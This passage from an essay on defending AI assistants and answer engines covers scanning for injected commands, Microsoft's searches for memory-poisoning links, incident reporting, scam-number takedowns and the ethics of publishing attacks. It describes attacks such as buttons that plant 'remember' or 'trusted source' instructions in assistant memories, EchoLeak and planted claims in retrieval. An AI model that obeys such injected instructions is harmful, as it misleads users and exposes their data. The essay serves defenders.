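Defenders detect planted claims sooner when they repeat their test questions, and repeated scans of the web can help them detect injected commands sooner. Google could report a rise in malicious cases only because it had scanned several versions of the same archive. If it also published the counts, defenders could judge whether the rise was large enough to act on.

Organisations can scan their own traffic too. Microsoft published searches that look through email and Teams messages for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source", and another that shows who clicked them. An administrator can then ask those users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete anything they don't recognise. The searches cover the last seven days by default and can go back 30, so a company that first looks several months later will miss most of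 the clicks. Defenders could also watch the places where attackers get their tools. The CiteMET buttons had a public name, a blog post and a downloadable package, and anyone following search-marketing blogs could have seen them months before Microsoft's report.

Shared incident reports would help most if they recorded enough for someone else to check them, including the product, the exact question, the date, the answer, its sources and how many times the reporter asked. OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery report as "not reproducible", and a count of attempts would have shown whether the failure to reproduce it was significant. Companies also need a process for receiving reports and assigning them. Gavish describes a Google catalogue that collects attacks from the company's own testers, its reward programme and public sources, then assigns each one to a team. But Google told the Dark Sourcery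 researchers that misleading answers were outside the reward programme, so planted claims are less likely to enter this process than injected commands.

Takedowns work best when they remove something all the copies share, such as the scammer's phone number. Deleting one page leaves the others online, and answer engines can keep citing deleted pages for days. If the phone company disconnects the number, every copy becomes useless at once. The scammer can buy another number, but then has to plant it again. Whoever requests the takedown should also tell the answer engines, so that they can drop stored copies.

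### Whether researchers should publish attacks

A serious objection is that all of this relies on public demonstrations, which attackers can read too. Marketing teams were testing the memory buttons within days of a simple method appearing online, according to the person promoting the method. The altered version of Cline came out eight days after a researcher published the flaw.

Most published attacks don't spread like that. CIO Dive reports that in 2025 VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 software flaws. The number of exploits rose 16.5%, largely because of AI-generated code, much of which didn't work. Less than 1% of flaws were exploited in the wild. The number of flaws exploited early isn't rising either. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Google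 found no significant use of the data-theft prompt injections that researchers had published the year before.

Publication can help defenders even if it leads attackers to start sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers start 14 months after a paper appears, but would otherwise have worked out the method and started in month 24. With the paper, the 21-month redesign leaves users exposed for seven months. Without it, the first report comes seven months after the attack starts and the redesign takes another 18, so users are exposed for 25 months.

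The argument fails for defenders who don't read the research, because they gain nothing from it and the attack reaches them ten months sooner. Cline's maintainers, for example, reportedly didn't respond even to a private report. The argument also fails if attackers would never have found the method without the research. That is unlikely for hidden text and fake phone numbers, which are older than the research, but more plausible for a chain of flaws that takes experts to assemble.

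A delay before publication can deal with part of the problem. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between the most advanced AI models gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner argues that blocking access indefinitely won't work, because the cost of any given ability keeps falling, but that a short delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare. This reasoning fits attacks on retrieval fairly well, since agents are making them cheaper.

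How long to wait before disclosing an attack depends on who can fix the problem. Aim Labs withheld EchoLeak until Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers, which protected every customer. Nestaas and colleagues gave the search companies 90 days, which was enough for the two-month filter but far too little for the redesign. Nobody can fix a planted claim for the whole web, so a long delay in disclosing one mainly keeps other defenders uninformed.

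Researchers can also describe how an attack works without printing text that someone could copy. But this would make it harder to scan for attacks. Khodayari and colleagues built their list of search phrases partly from published demonstrations, and Google could look for the 2025 data-theft prompts only because their wording was public. Sharing the exact text privately with the companies that run such scans would avoid most of this problem, although smaller projects would probably not receive it.
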